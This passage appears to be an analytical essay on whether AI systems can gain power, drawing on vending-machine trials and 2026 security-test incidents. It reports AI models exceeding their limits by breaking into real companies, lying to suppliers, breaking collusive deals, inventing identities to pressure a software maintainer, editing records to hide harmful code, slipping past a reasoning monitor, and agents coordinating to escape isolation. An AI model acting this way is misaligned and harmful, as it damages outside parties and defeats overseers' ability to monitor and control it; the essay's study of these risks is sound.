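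Claudius lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. During an identity crisis, it also presented itself as a human. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*, it backed down when it realized the date was April Fool's Day, and falsely told employees someone had instructed it to pretend.

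In a second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave Claudius a tool for tracking customers, and opened shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Because the models and the tools both changed, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence, and Anthropic attributes much of it to changes in the setup. Customers could still manipulate Claudius, and it still made legal mistakes.

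Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Vending-Bench 2* that each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the model starts each run with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

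In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street and let them email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition lowers prices, so this is not directly comparable with the $63,000, but a good human manager would probably still have earned more.

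The winner, Claude Opus 5, used very different methods from Claudius. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it agreed minimum prices with its rivals and then secretly undercut them, breaking 11 agreements in all, and that it also lied to suppliers. The best model was now taking advantage of others, when a year earlier the typical failure was that people took advantage of the model. However, the simulation ends after a year, so a bad reputation has no effect beyond that point. Real suppliers would stop dealing with a customer who kept lying to them, which is a small example of the trouble Myerson's autocrats have in recruiting supporters.

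### Bad judgment, no body and no authority

Claudius's lack of hands hardly mattered. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose AI agents make every business decision. The agents can pay Andon Labs to do physical tasks such as restocking. An AI with a little money can therefore hire people for simple physical work, which is an assumption of the conditional claim.

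A body would not have helped much. In Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test, language models directed a robot through simple household tasks. The best model completed 40 percent of them, compared with 95 percent for humans. dvmblog (2026) attributes the gap to the models' poor understanding of space, which is more a lack of intelligence than of equipment.

Claudius's losses in the first phase came mostly from bad judgment. A human with the same fridge, the same customers and no more authority would not have sold metal cubes at a huge loss. These failures are weak evidence for the input view, because a more intelligent system could have avoided them without extra resources.

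The trials also provide little evidence about how an AI would get authority, because Anthropic gave Claudius the shop, the customers and the right to set prices. Claudius could open in New York only because Anthropic decided that it should, whereas a successful human shopkeeper could have saved the profits and opened a second branch.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had got into computer systems without permission. Most cases happened in tests by the security company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left one open.

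Anthropic disclosed three cases in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and added a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the company was real but carried on.
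- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. The repository removed the software within about an hour, but the model was preparing another attempt when its session ran out of time.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

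Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model used passwords it had guessed or found published online. Google says the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google also says that no damage resulted and that it does not consider the behaviour misaligned, or contrary to what the model's developers intended.

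Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service (Shepparton News). Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed that company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar break-in from Irregular's tests.

These targets were easy. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company with the unlucky name lacked several common protections, and most leading models would have had little trouble getting in. Irregular also says such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But AI companies run so many tests that even rare incidents add up. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

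### What the models were trying to do

Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Its first report attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, since the models had reason to think everything they could reach was part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic took a harsher view of Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed copies of the model each piece of information from its run separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent. It seems to have explained away evidence that would have forced it to stop.

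Anthropic later tested an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did much better. It would therefore help for AI systems that guard other AI systems to check what a system does as well as how it explains itself.

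Mythos 5 behaved worse in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, the model invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This was a real attempt to persuade someone to act against their own interests, which the persuasion experiments did not test. The maintainer refused, but AISI says that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

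### Agents that began to work together

The most serious incident took place inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from the internet and, in many cases, from each other. The agents found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, used one of those systems as a message board and got online. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to find answers to test problems they could not solve.

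The agents divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to collect access and login details that might be useful to the group. This resembles the early stage of a takeover more closely than anything in the shop trials. It also supports the idea that an AI's copies could be ready-made allies, since the agents cooperated even though OpenAI had given them separate tasks.

However, the agents did not work together very well. They got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. One agent hesitated because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but within six minutes another told it to go ahead. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it. The effort did not raise their scores.

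OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. The first message dates from 12 May, and a team noticed some of the activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system for other reasons. This erased the message board, but the agents soon set up a new one. Security staff began to uncover the full extent of the activity on 19 July. OpenAI then stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible.

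The agents never controlled whether they kept running. They had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research network, but the company still owned the machines. To survive a shutdown, an agent would have needed to copy itself to hardware that OpenAI could not switch off, and then keep that hardware running without its owner noticing.

### How much hacking ability has improved

The incidents don't show how fast hacking ability is growing, because many of the targets were easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to measure this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval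 of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear how much better the model was at finding new flaws. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is unsurprising if few flaws remained, but curl is only one program.

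AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a clear improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn reported on the news site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The OpenAI incident suggests that such systems may not be safe for long, since the agents used previously unknown flaws to break into two companies with considerable technical expertise.

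### From access to power

The break-ins are good evidence for part of the conditional claim. Given a computer and a network connection, the models gained unauthorized access through skill alone. They needed no body, legal standing or allies, because everything they attacked was digital. The OpenAI case gives slightly more support to the strong claim, because the agents found their own way onto the internet. But they started with a lot of computing power and a connection to OpenAI's internal systems, which is far more than a single conversation with an operator.

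None of the models turned this access into money, allies or lasting control, as a defender of the input view could point out, but most of them weren't trying to. Gemini stopped by itself and Mythos 5 ran out of time, so neither case shows that people could have stopped a more determined system.

Cases where a model couldn't get something it needed are more informative. Before Mythos 5 could publish its software, it needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Although it could break into a company's database, it couldn't find a way to pay for a phone number, even with cryptocurrency. Lack of money only delayed it, because it eventually found a free email service that worked. In AISI's test, the model needed another person's approval and found no way around that.

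Human criminals have long turned stolen access into money, for example by demanding ransoms, so an AI seeking money could probably learn to do the same. But those criminals have not come close to ruling a country. Getting into a computer system may be one of the easier steps towards power, and these incidents provide no evidence about the later steps. Today's models are also far from superintelligent, and most of those involved were only working to finish a task.

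### Who gains from AI's abilities

For now, the benefits of AI's skills go mostly to the people who own or use the systems. The founder of Preseen kept the profits from its forecasts, and whatever AI has added to national output has gone to companies, workers and customers. AI's hacking skill has also helped many defenders. Epoch AI cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which said leading models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

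The models lost some of their freedom because of the break-ins. OpenAI restricted its models' internet access and used more computing power to monitor their reasoning, and Anthropic tightened its rules for outside testers. Within days of Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning how well the company contained its models. These responses fit the theory of coalitions, in which others combine against a member who looks too strong.

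Claudius, by contrast, got more shops and better tools without breaking into anything, because Anthropic wanted to see what it could do with them. Companies similarly give AI agents access to their email, code and accounts because they expect the agents to be useful. An AI seeking power might therefore gain more by doing good work for its owners than by attacking strangers. It would have to keep its owners' trust as long as they could revoke its access.
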